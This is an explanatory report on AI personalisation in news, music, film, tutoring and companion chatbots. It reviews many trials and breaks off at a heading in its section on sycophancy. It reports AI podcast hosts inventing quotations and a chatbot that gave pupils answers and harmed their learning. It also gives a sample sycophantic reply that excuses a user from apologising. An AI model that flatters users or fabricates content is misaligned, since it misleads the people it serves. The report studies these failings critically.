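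In December 2025 the *Washington Post* added "Your Personal Podcast" to its app, with AI hosts who discuss stories selected according to the listener's interests. Listeners could change the topics, the length and the voices. Within days the news site Semafor reported that staff had found mispronunciations, invented or misattributed quotations and commentary that the paper had never published. The paper had released the podcast as an experimental product even though between 68% and 84% of the scripts had failed to meet its standards in its own tests before the launch.

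Those errors matter more in a personal podcast than in a printed article. If a newspaper misquotes a senator on its front page, the senator's office will probably call within hours, but the senator may never hear of a misquotation in one listener's briefing. The *Post*'s staff found the problems because they were looking for them in the first week.

Google also holds a US patent, published on 27 January 2026, for an "AI-generated content page tailored to a specific user". PPC Land's *Google's patent to replace your website with an AI page* explains that the system could replace the page people reach after clicking an advertisement with one assembled on the spot from the user's search history, signals about the context, and data on how well the advertiser's original page had performed. Two people who click on the same advertisement for tents might see different pages, one about camping with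 toddlers and the other about winter climbing.

The examiner approved this patent, unlike the application for My Channel. But a patent only gives Google the right to stop others from using the invention, and Google may never use it itself. The patent concerns advertisers' pages. Some website owners fear that Google will do the same to articles, but that is a prediction that goes beyond what PPC Land describes.

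Readers have shown limited interest in liquid content. For its *Digital News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, asked people in 48 countries and territories which uses of AI in news interested them. The most popular options were summaries, at 27%, and translation, at 24%, which are the simplest forms of liquid content. In another of the institute's surveys that year, covering six countries, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by humans and 12% with news made entirely by AI.

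Such answers don't reliably predict what people will do once a feature is free and one tap away. People who say they dislike "AI news" in a survey may still read an AI summary at the top of a search page. Still, the surveys suggest that publishers are keener on liquid content than their readers are, and that readers care more about saving time than about getting news tailored to them.

### Music on request and music by heart rate

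Generated music is the most mature of these markets. Suno, an American company, sells subscriptions to a service that turns a typed description into a finished song with lyrics and vocals, usually in under two minutes. A father can order a country song about his daughter's first bicycle, which no record label would have made for him. This is customisation, since Suno works from what he types.

The Berlin company Endel comes closer to personalisation with an app that generates continuous background sound for sleep, concentration or relaxation. The app adapts the sound to the time of day, the weather, the listener's movement and, if she allows it, her heart rate. A fast pulse is an unreliable sign of mood, as the research on smartwatches found, but a mistake here does little harm. If the app misreads a pulse that rose because she climbed the stairs, she gets slightly brisker background sound,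 whereas a film made for the wrong mood would waste her evening.

The big streaming services mostly combine generated and existing material. For example, Spotify's AI DJ uses a synthetic voice to make remarks between tracks based on the user's listening history, but the tracks are ordinary recordings that a recommender system has chosen.

In a 2025 Ipsos survey for the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, and 97% could not correctly say which ones AI had made. Deezer also reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of its daily uploads but only about 0.5% of its streams. Demand therefore looks very low relative to supply, but stream counts may be misleading for personal music, because a song about one girl's bicycle might be played only forty times and still be exactly what her father wanted.

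### What still stands in the way

**Cost.** A studio spreads the cost of a film over its audience. If a film costs $100 million and 50 million people see it, each viewer has to bring in $2. A generated film costs far less to make, but one viewer has to cover all of it. If she pays $15 a month and watches 20 films, each film has to cost less than 75 cents, even if the service has no other expenses. Sora could not make short clips profitable. Advertising might help, which is presumably why Google's filing includes a component for it, and computing keeps getting cheaper. A service can also save money by changing only a few scenes of a shared film, so partly tailored films may well come first.

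Coherence is harder to maintain over a ninety-minute film than a three-minute song. According to USC's account of Showrunner, the system could add a hundredth episode to a long-running series but could not write the second episode of a new one. The long-running series supplies characters, settings and habits to copy.

More recent examples are longer, but it's hard to know how much of the work people did. In the autumn of 2026 the BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, said that a 50-minute AI-made episode of *Doctor Who* that somebody had sent him was "pretty good" (Hibbs, 2026, *Russell T Davies responds after BBC director-general claims AI Doctor Who episode*). Brittin had spent 18 years at Google and was speaking about the power of AI, so he may have been a lenient judge. *Doctor Who* also has six decades of episodes for an AI to imitate.

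The British sitcom *No Big Deal*, which appeared on YouTube in September 2026, told a new story in 24 minutes. AI generated every character, location and scene, but Andrew Dickinson wrote the script, which went through more than 65 rewrites, according to Token Runner's *The All-AI Sitcom* (2026). He turned to AI because traditional production would have been "slow and prohibitively expensive". This saves money for a writer with one script and a public audience, but a service that makes a new film for each viewer every night can't have a human rewrite each one 65 times.

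**Rights.** Content like Google's cricket fan example requires the cricketer's permission, or at least legal advice, as does any film that casts a living star. David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, is suing Google because he believes that a male voice in its podcast tool NotebookLM imitates his. Google calls the claim baseless, according to Fike (2026) in *Google's Latest AI Idea Is a TV Channel*.

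The three major record companies sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings. Some have since settled in exchange for licences. Udio's settlement with Universal stopped users from downloading the songs they had made, even if they thought of those songs as their own. Showrunner's users may also lack control over what they make. Saatchi told TheWrap that whoever provides the model of a story world would own everything that people generate with it.

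The *Guardian* gave *No Big Deal* zero stars and compared some of its characters to "nightmarish waxworks". PC Gamer's *Maybe nobody wants this and it won't work* found Showrunner's scenes bleak, monotone and ugly. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey cited by Fike, 49% of Americans had a negative view of companies that use AI-generated advertising. Majorities in both parties disapproved of artificial people or voices in advertisements, even when the company disclosed them.

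These are judgements of work made for the public, and people may apply other standards to something about themselves. Families happily watch shaky, badly lit videos of their own weddings. A mediocre film with a viewer's late grandfather in it might hold her attention better than *Exit Valley* would. Nobody has yet published a good test of whether it would, or of whether she would want to watch another the next evening.

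## Do lessons tailored to a pupil teach better?

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on AI tutors, some with more than a thousand pupils, and many found that pupils learned more with the tutor. But most compared a complete tutoring package with ordinary lessons, so it's unclear how much personalisation contributed. The evidence is strongest for tailoring lessons to pupils' level, errors and pace, and much weaker for tailoring them to pupils' interests, favourite formats or mood.

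### One fractions problem, tailored in two ways

Suppose a teacher asks three pupils to add 1/2 and 1/3. Maya answers 2/5 because she added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. Leo answers 2/6 because he knew he needed sixths but forgot to convert the top numbers. Priya correctly answers 5/6 in ten seconds.

A tutor who tailors to need would do something different for each pupil. She could ask Maya whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, so that Maya sees she has added something and ended up with less. She could have Leo cut half a bar of chocolate into sixths and count the pieces. Priya should get a harder problem. The tutor only needs to know how the three answered.

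A tutor who tailors lessons to what a pupil likes might learn that Maya plays football and rewrite the problem so that her team trains for half an hour in the morning and a third of an hour in the evening. Maya may find this version more interesting, but she can still add the tops and bottoms of the fractions and get 2/5 of an hour. That is 24 minutes, which is less than the morning session alone. If she notices this, the story has helped her, but a story about baking would have helped in the same way.

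Mood can matter to both tutors. A tired pupil may want an easier problem, and may also need one.

### AI tutors against ordinary lessons

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most educational interventions achieve no more than that, according to a review cited in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*.

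One of the best-known studies found a far larger effect. In autumn 2023, 194 Harvard students on a physics course took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half started with the class and half with the tutor. They averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and their learning gains were about twice as large with the tutor (Harvard Gazette, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024). Miller and Kestin, who led the study, put the gains at close to a standard deviation.

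The class was a reasonable comparison, since its students solved problems together with an instructor's help. Gregory Kestin also gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes that he planned to use in class, according to The Hechinger Report. But students with the tutor worked alone, at their own speed, and got feedback on their own answers. Any of these differences could explain the gain. Students also took the test right after a single lesson.

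Success during a lesson can also be misleading. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand maths pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, some with a version that had safeguards for learning, and some without AI. The ordinary chat raised practice grades by 48% and the safeguarded one by 127%.

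When the researchers then took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chat scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, because many had relied on it too much. The safeguards removed most of this harm, a much weaker result than a 127% improvement in practice would suggest. Both chats responded to whatever each pupil asked, so the trial tested the effect of the safeguards, not of personalisation. But it does show that software that gives pupils exactly what they ask for can leave them knowing less than pupils who never had it.

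Google's trial in Britain had more careful supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor worked alone, and in others LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted messages that a human tutor approved or changed.

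When pupils retried a question, 93% succeeded after help from LearnLM, 91% after help from a human tutor and 65% after a hint. On the next topic, a better test of learning, the figures were 66%, 61% and 56%, so LearnLM's advantage over hints fell from 28 percentage points to 10. Its lead over human tutors there was uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

Even the pre-written hints depended on which wrong answer the pupil had chosen, so Maya and Leo would have received different ones. The trial therefore compared a conversation with a fixed message, both tailored to the error. LearnLM also had no information about a pupil's earlier sessions. One tutor missed being able to greet a girl she had already helped twice.

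Google has since run a larger trial in Sierra Leone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes 48 maths classrooms with 1,763 pupils. Some classrooms carried on as usual, while others used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports that scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most. This trial, too, compared the whole tool with ordinary lessons.

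The results were more modest when ordinary American schools used an AI tutor for two years. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where randomly chosen year groups spent their remedial maths sessions on the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The site used each pupil's latest test results to choose exercises at the right level. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Good human tutoring raises scores by around 0.3, but the programme cost only about $15 per pupil per year.

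Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days. They messaged it in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which limits how much they can gain from help tailored to their errors. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

### Testing the tailoring alone

Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks many pupils don't know what to ask. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, she argues that to be truly personalised, a tutor should work out what a pupil ought to try next as well as answer the questions they type.

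Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tested this idea on 770 pupils from ten high schools in Taipei who were learning to program in Python. All the pupils had the same lessons and AI tutor for five months. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the order for the other half.

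The software estimated each pupil's current skill, how fast they were learning, and the highest level they were likely to reach. It kept many possible combinations of these estimates and updated the probability of each after every problem, based on how many serious attempts the pupil needed and the quality of their chats with the tutor. Asking what a line of code meant, for example, counted differently from asking for the answer. The software then simulated many sequences of future problems, picked the best, gave the pupil the first problem in that sequence, and repeated the process.

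On a written exam without devices, pupils given the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, though the uncertainty is wide (about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The adaptive group completed about as many problems as the other group, but spent more time and made more attempts.

This is the best evidence that tailoring to need helps, because the two groups differed only in the problems they were given. But the adaptive group also got harder problems on average, so some of the gain may have come from harder practice rather than a better fit. Chung and colleagues doubt this, but they rely on a pilot with only 28 pupils, far too few to settle it. The pupils in both groups had also volunteered for a course that could help them get into university. The Hechinger Report pointed out that many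 were highly motivated and had well-educated parents.

Beginners gained most in Taipei, while strong pupils gained most in Sierra Leone, possibly because Guided Learning depends on what pupils type, whereas the Taipei software chose the next problem automatically. This is only a guess, since the two trials also differed in subject, country and length.

Adapting the pace alone may not be enough. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 American pupils maths practice with or without AI help, and separately varied whether pupils had to master one type of problem before moving on. According to FutureEd, when a pupil gets a problem such as 8¼ ÷ 3¾ wrong, the AI tutor, Numi, immediately takes them through it step by step.

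Pupils with AI help answered fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. The mastery rule helped more pupils get three answers right in a row, but on its own it didn't improve their scores a week later. Pupils who had both the rule and AI help had the most promising scores, though their gains were only marginally significant. Pupils who have to repeat a type of problem need a way to find out what they are doing wrong.

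### Interests and learning styles

Generative AI makes it easy to rewrite a lesson around a pupil's hobbies. Google's experimental system Learn Your Way first rewrites a textbook chapter for the pupil's school grade. It then replaces suitable passages with versions based on her chosen interest and highlights the changes. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2025) gives an example in which Newton's third law appears in one version for basketball fans and another for art lovers. The system can also turn the chapter into slides, an audio lesson, a narrated video or a diagram.

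Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, had 60 American teenagers study a chapter on the adolescent brain, half with Learn Your Way and half with an ordinary digital textbook. Learn Your Way users averaged 9.2 out of 12 on a test straight afterwards, compared with 8.2 for the textbook group. On a short test at least three days later, they averaged 4.7 out of 6, compared with 4.0. They also enjoyed the lesson more.

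The gain could have come from the quizzes, which every Learn Your Way user took and no textbook reader had. Heldreth and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate the effect of the rewritten text from that of the quizzes and feedback. Learn Your Way users also studied for longer, 31 minutes on average compared with 22. The researchers found no clear effect of study time, but 60 pupils is a small sample for ruling one out. They also tested for a difference in only one direction, and an ordinary two-sided test would have put both results just outside the usual threshold for significance.

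A 2024 experiment by Leong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of tailoring material to learners' interests. A vocabulary app generated personalised sentences and stories for its users, who felt more motivated but did not learn more.

Candace Walkington, an American education researcher, had a better result in 2013. She gave 145 algebra pupils story problems in either a standard version or one rewritten around their interests. Pupils with the rewritten problems worked faster and more accurately, especially when turning a story into an equation, and they kept some of that advantage after returning to standard problems. Her later work with Matthew Bernacki suggests that problems need a deeper connection to a pupil's interest than swapping apples for footballs, because a pupil who likes football may work out goal averages for fun or may just watch it.

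There is even less support for matching lessons to "learning styles", the idea that people learn best in different ways, for example from pictures or from words. In 2008 the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues argued that proving it would require showing that "visual" learners do better with pictures and "verbal" learners do better with words. If everyone does better with pictures, teachers should use pictures for everyone. Pashler's team found hardly any studies that tested this properly, and several of those contradicted the idea. A 2024 meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger found a small average benefit from matching, but the required pattern appeared in only about a quarter of the outcomes, and they judged that too little to justify matching lessons to learning styles in schools.

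Some pupils still believe in learning styles. Several of the teenagers who had only the textbook told Heldreth and colleagues that they were visual learners or learned best from videos. Yet only four of the 30 who had Learn Your Way opened the video. A tutor that asked pupils for their learning style and taught to match it would give them what they said they wanted, but there is little reason to expect better results.

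### When people write with a personalised assistant

*AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that personalisation can make people work harder at one stage and less hard at the next. In the study, 46 adults read two opposing newspaper articles on a subject such as vaping or social media, then wrote an essay of 350 to 500 words. Everyone could highlight passages while reading and ask GPT-4.1 for suggestions while writing. The AI drew on both full articles for 22 people. The other 24 knew that it would draw only on the passages they highlighted.

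| Average per person | AI used the full articles | AI used only the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Reading time | 6.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| AI suggestions accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Edits while writing | 1,847 | 588 |
| Length of the essay | 515 words | 415 words |
| Share of the essay left as the AI wrote it | 71% | 92% |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
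| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Credit given to oneself (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The personalised group read for longer and highlighted far more, but wrote less of the essay and felt it was less their own. Within that group, the heaviest highlighters accepted more of the AI's suggestions and felt less ownership and satisfaction. In the other group, heavy highlighters edited more. Qin and colleagues conclude that highlighting had changed from a way to understand the articles into a way of "feeding the AI".

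That may be right, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The AI couldn't use anything that people in the personalised group hadn't highlighted, so highlighting nearly half of the text was a sensible precaution. Qin and colleagues call the extra reading "superficial", but that is their interpretation, since they didn't test how well anyone understood the articles or grade the essays. The participants were also adults doing a single task, not pupils learning to write over a school year.

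The feature was arguably closer to customisation, since people chose the highlights and knew what they were for. They still lost some of their sense of authorship despite this control. Both groups also let the AI write most of the essay, so a teacher would have reason to worry about either version.

### Useful difficulty and a common text

Critics of pleasing lessons argue that learning often has to feel hard. Psychologists speak of "desirable difficulties", which slow pupils down during practice but help them remember later. Recalling a rule from memory is harder than rereading it, for example, and usually teaches more. A tutor that learned from pupils' ratings or finishing times might remove these difficulties, much as a video service might learn to make cliffhangers. The Turkish trial supports part of this argument, since pupils did well while GPT-4 was helping and badly afterwards. AEI's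 *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* draws a similar conclusion from that trial and the Taipei one.

Defenders of tailoring reply that good tutors have always adapted their lessons. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* quotes a complaint about classes "pitched to the median", which bore strong pupils and leave struggling ones behind. A problem is only usefully difficult if the pupil can solve it with effort, so one that bores one pupil may be right for another. Human tutors also make lessons easier when they have to. In the British trial, 44% of their edits to LearnLM's messages adjusted the pace, often because pupils who already had the answer were tired of questions about how they had got it.

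The trials suggest that a tutor works better when it adapts the difficulty to the pupil without simply pleasing them. In Taipei, pupils got better exam results with software that, on average, chose harder problems, and in Turkey safeguards largely prevented the harm from easy answers. No trial here directly compared tailoring lessons to what pupils need with tailoring them to what pupils like. Researchers could do so by giving every pupil the same AI tutor, separately varying the difficulty and the match to pupils' interests, and testing everyone without AI some weeks later.

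Critics also object that a class needs a common text. Pupils who have read the same story can quote a sentence and disagree about what it means, which is harder when each has read a version tailored to her own reading level and hobby. Learn Your Way reduces the problem by keeping the original chapter available, but pupils who never open it may have few sentences in common. This matters less for fractions, where everyone still has to reach the same answer, than for a poem, where the class is studying the exact words. A teacher could give everyone the same poem and tailor only the exercises.

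The trials can't settle this objection because they measured each pupil's learning or feelings separately. Even in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, where whole classrooms or year groups received the AI tutor, the main results were individual maths scores. To test it, researchers would have to give some classes a common text and others personalised versions, then compare how well the pupils could discuss what they had read with one another.

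## What does regular talk with a personalised assistant change in its users?

People who talk to an AI assistant every day can feel closer to it within a week, and may become less comfortable asking other people for advice. But in the trials that tested personalisation, most changes were about as large when the assistant knew nothing about its users. This is some evidence against the common worry that an assistant becomes harder to give up as it learns more about someone.

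### Five days of talking about relationships

The Google DeepMind experiment that Akbulut and colleagues published in September 2026 tested this worry most directly. Each of its 992 participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. On the third day they discussed someone who drained their energy, on the fourth a time when somebody had hurt them, and on the fifth a difficult conversation they needed to have.

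The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Two groups used the personalised chatbots described earlier, one with a running memory and the other with a survey profile of the user's work, politics, hobbies, values and recent life events. The third used a control chatbot that started afresh each day. Participants noticed the personalisation, and rated both personalised chatbots well above the control on questions such as whether the chatbot seemed to know them well.

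After each session, participants picked one of seven pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day on this seven-point scale (d = 0.19), and perceived usefulness rose too (d = 0.12 a day), with no clear difference between the arms. Here d is the effect divided by the variation that the statistical model leaves unexplained, which for daily ratings is roughly how much one person's answers vary from day to day. This makes the effects look larger than they would if compared with the differences between people.

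The table compares each personalised arm with the control. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Memory (d) | Survey (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, average over five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Self-reported disclosure over the whole study | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Daily growth in counted disclosures | 0.08* | no clear difference |
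| Willingness to act on advice, day one | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 |

To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised a bonus for each one that was physically possible. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them supposedly impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. People in the personalised arms accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. Those in the memory arm accepted about half a suggestion more on average, but the extra ones were plausible, so accepting them was reasonable.

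This was a weak test. The "impossible" uses for a paperclip included weighing down paper and replacing a compass needle, but a paperclip can hold down a small piece of paper, and a magnetised one can work as a compass needle. Participants also all got the same pre-written suggestions, on a subject unrelated to their lives, so people who rejected silly ideas about paperclips might still follow bad advice about their marriages.

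The results on disclosure depend on how the researchers measured it. Participants in every arm rated their conversations as more intimate as the days went by, and personalisation made no difference. But the researchers had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that people revealed. This count rose by 0.16 a day in the control arm and 0.25 in the memory arm, where people shared more opinions and personal experiences in particular. They may have been telling the chatbot more without noticing. Or a chatbot that brings up yesterday's quarrel may prompt an update, which adds to the count without being especially intimate.

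Participants also rated how willing they were to act on the day's advice. After the first session, people in both personalised arms were less willing, by 0.34 points out of seven with memory and 0.39 with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon, but this can't explain the result in the memory arm, where the chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on.

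A better explanation, given in a footnote, is that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, which the control chatbot lacked. They were also told to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, a rule that does not appear in the published control instructions. These instructions stayed in place all week, so they could also have affected later results. The estimates imply that by the fifth day the gap in willingness had shrunk by about half in the survey arm but only by about a quarter in the memory arm.

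### Comfort with asking other people

Before and after the study, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, or a chatbot for advice on personal issues. According to Akbulut and colleagues, participants in the control and memory arms became less comfortable asking people. In the survey arm, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same.

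If this is right, one kind of personalisation protected people from a side effect of talking to AI. The researchers' explanation is that a chatbot with a large file on someone feels like a machine, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a friend. A chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation behaves more like a person.

But the control chatbot remembered nothing, and its users became less comfortable with people too. People in the survey arm also felt no less close to their chatbot and found it no less friendly. The effect was modest. After the study, people were more comfortable with the chatbot than with experts, and this gap was 0.30 points smaller in the survey arm than in the control arm. The gap for friends was 0.25 points smaller, just short of statistical significance. The researchers had also changed their planned analysis, combining all four kinds of adviser in one model.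 They give a sensible reason, but another team should repeat the result before anyone designs a product around it.

The finding that people ended up most comfortable with the chatbot also has a problem, because the first survey was about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, whereas the second was about the one they had just used for five days. Someone might distrust chatbots in general and still be happy with that one.

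A bigger gap in the design is that every participant talked to an AI. Spending five days thinking about draining friends and old injuries might make anyone less keen to confide in people, even without a chatbot. Including a group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the topics.

Most of the differences between the arms, including those in counted disclosures, plausible suggestions and willingness to follow advice, came from exploratory analyses. The researchers didn't correct for the number of tests, and with 16 outcomes a few of these differences could easily have arisen by chance. The null results are also somewhat uncertain, because the team planned for 380 people per arm to detect effects of d = 0.30 and ended up with about 330. Personalisation could have raised average closeness by as much as a third of a point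 without the experiment detecting it.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of an assistant's memory and friendliness separately. Almost 2,000 British adults talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated government policy. Half of all participants had a model with memory.

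The researchers also assigned each person a model with one of five levels of "relationship-seeking", which they set using a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model warm, jokey, and more likely to claim feelings and signal that it cared about the relationship, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Users can persuade a model to drop a style set by its prompt, but they had little success changing the style set by the vector.

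Giving the model memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found it, or on their emotional or social health. They did notice the memory, scoring the model 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33 without it. Memory also shifted their view of the model about 3 points out of 100 from "tool" towards "friend", and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious.

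Warmth had much larger effects than memory, moving ratings 14.5 points towards "friend" and raising scores for seeming conscious by 11 points. Even without memory, warm models scored 13 points higher than cold ones for seeming to remember the user. People can evidently mistake a friendly manner for personal knowledge, which may be one reason real memory added so little.

As the warm models' appeal faded, their lead over the cold ones in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session. Yet people felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, especially conversations with warm models. Kirk and colleagues call this a split between "liking" and "wanting", and found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that among every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm model, one more showed this pattern than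 among 11 who debated policy with a cold one.

This falls short of addiction. The researchers sorted people by whether each measure went up or down, so even slight changes counted. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, and it is fairly normal to be sorry that something is ending.

A month of warm conversations with an AI didn't improve people's wellbeing compared with a month of cold ones. People who discussed their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about policy (0.06 standard deviations). But they did no worse than a separate group who had only one AI conversation that month, so discussing emotions may have failed to help rather than caused harm. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between that group and the main trial.

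### Where the longer studies disagree

In the British trial, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, while closeness in the Google experiment rose every day. Both results could be right, since people may warm to a chatbot for a few days and then cool towards it. Kirk and colleagues took their first measurement at the end of week one, after a five-day study would have ended.

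A three-week American trial doesn't fit that account. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had people discuss personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions. Participants came to feel slightly more understood over the trial, whether they used an agreeable version or a neutral one. Neither version kept any memory between sessions, which suggests that people can come to feel understood without personalisation. The trials used different models and questions, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

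*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used PAIR, a companion with memory, for 14 days. They used it about as often throughout, but their messages got 4.3% shorter each day, which compounds to more than 40% by the end. They also rated it as slightly more helpful in the second week. This complicates the finding on disclosure, because it suggests that memory can save people effort as well as draw them out. Someone who has already explained who her sister is doesn't need to do so again. Shorter messages can still contain as many disclosures, so the result doesn't refute the Google count. Without a comparison group, people's growing familiarity with the system could explain the change equally well.

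The evidence that talking to AI shifts people away from human advisers is stronger. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose to talk to a person about personal issues fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, while the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% (participants could choose both).

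The trial assigned participants their topics, which makes the result more informative. The share choosing a person fell by about 10 percentage points among those who discussed personal matters, but by only 1.5 points among those who discussed impersonal ones. The topic therefore mattered, and daily chatbot use alone was not enough to produce the shift. However, the trial had no group that went without AI, and it recorded whom people said they would turn to, not whom they later turned to.

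In two shorter experiments by the same team, people shared an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to the stranger. People who had wanted an AI but got a person likewise became more willing to choose a person. An assistant that sometimes suggested ringing a friend might therefore make its users more willing to turn to people.

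Some people may be more susceptible to emotional dependence than others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) examined this dependence in the same 28-day trial. People who began with more trust in the chatbot, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent, according to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026).

Teenagers may also respond differently, and the Google and British trials recruited only adults. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns that remembered details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. It recommends letting users delete memories and letting them leave without emotional pressure. The small effects of memory on adults don't justify ignoring this advice, because a fifteen-year-old with few friends could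 respond quite differently from a paid volunteer of 34.

Four weeks is also short compared with how long some people keep an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. By contrast, the month-long British trial found no effect of warmth or memory on wellbeing, and in the American trial, users of the agreeable AI spent as much time with others as users of the neutral one.

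The harm may take longer than a month to appear, or it may mainly affect people who seek out a companion for themselves. People who were already withdrawing from others may also have kept using the app because they were lonely. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

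## Does personalisation make AI systems flatter their users?

Personalisation increases flattery in most models that researchers have tested, although the size of the effect varies greatly and a few models barely change. It isn't the main reason that assistants flatter people, since they often flatter users they have no information about.

### Agreement that nobody has earned

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or disagreement. A model that confirms that Paris is the capital of France is being accurate, not sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only "inappropriate agreement", where the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

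*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy from perspective sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, a model affirms a user's good opinion of herself, for example by telling her she was right to shout at a waiter. In perspective sycophancy, it reflects her outlook. It might explain a tax policy in conservative terms because she is a conservative, without praising her or endorsing the policy. Perspective sycophancy is harder to notice, and people can reasonably disagree about when it becomes excessive.

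A model can even flatter someone by contradicting them. In an example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user thinks he did something wrong, and the model tells him he did what was right for him.

Suppose Ann missed her sister's birthday dinner without warning because she was tired, and asks an assistant whether she was wrong. Her profile mentions that she works night shifts and dislikes phone calls.

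| Kind of answer | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Generic | Staying at home was fine, but you should have told her. Apologise and suggest another evening. |
| Helpfully personalised | After a run of night shifts it was reasonable to stay in, but she was left waiting. Since you dislike phone calls, send her a message today and offer a date in your week off. |
| Sycophantic | You work nights and do so much for everyone. You were right to put yourself first, and a sister who cares about you will understand. |

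Both personalised replies mention the night shifts, but the helpful one uses Ann's profile to make it easier for her to apologise, while the sycophantic one uses it to excuse her from apologising. A test that only checked whether the model used her profile would score them equally.

### Two weeks of students' chats

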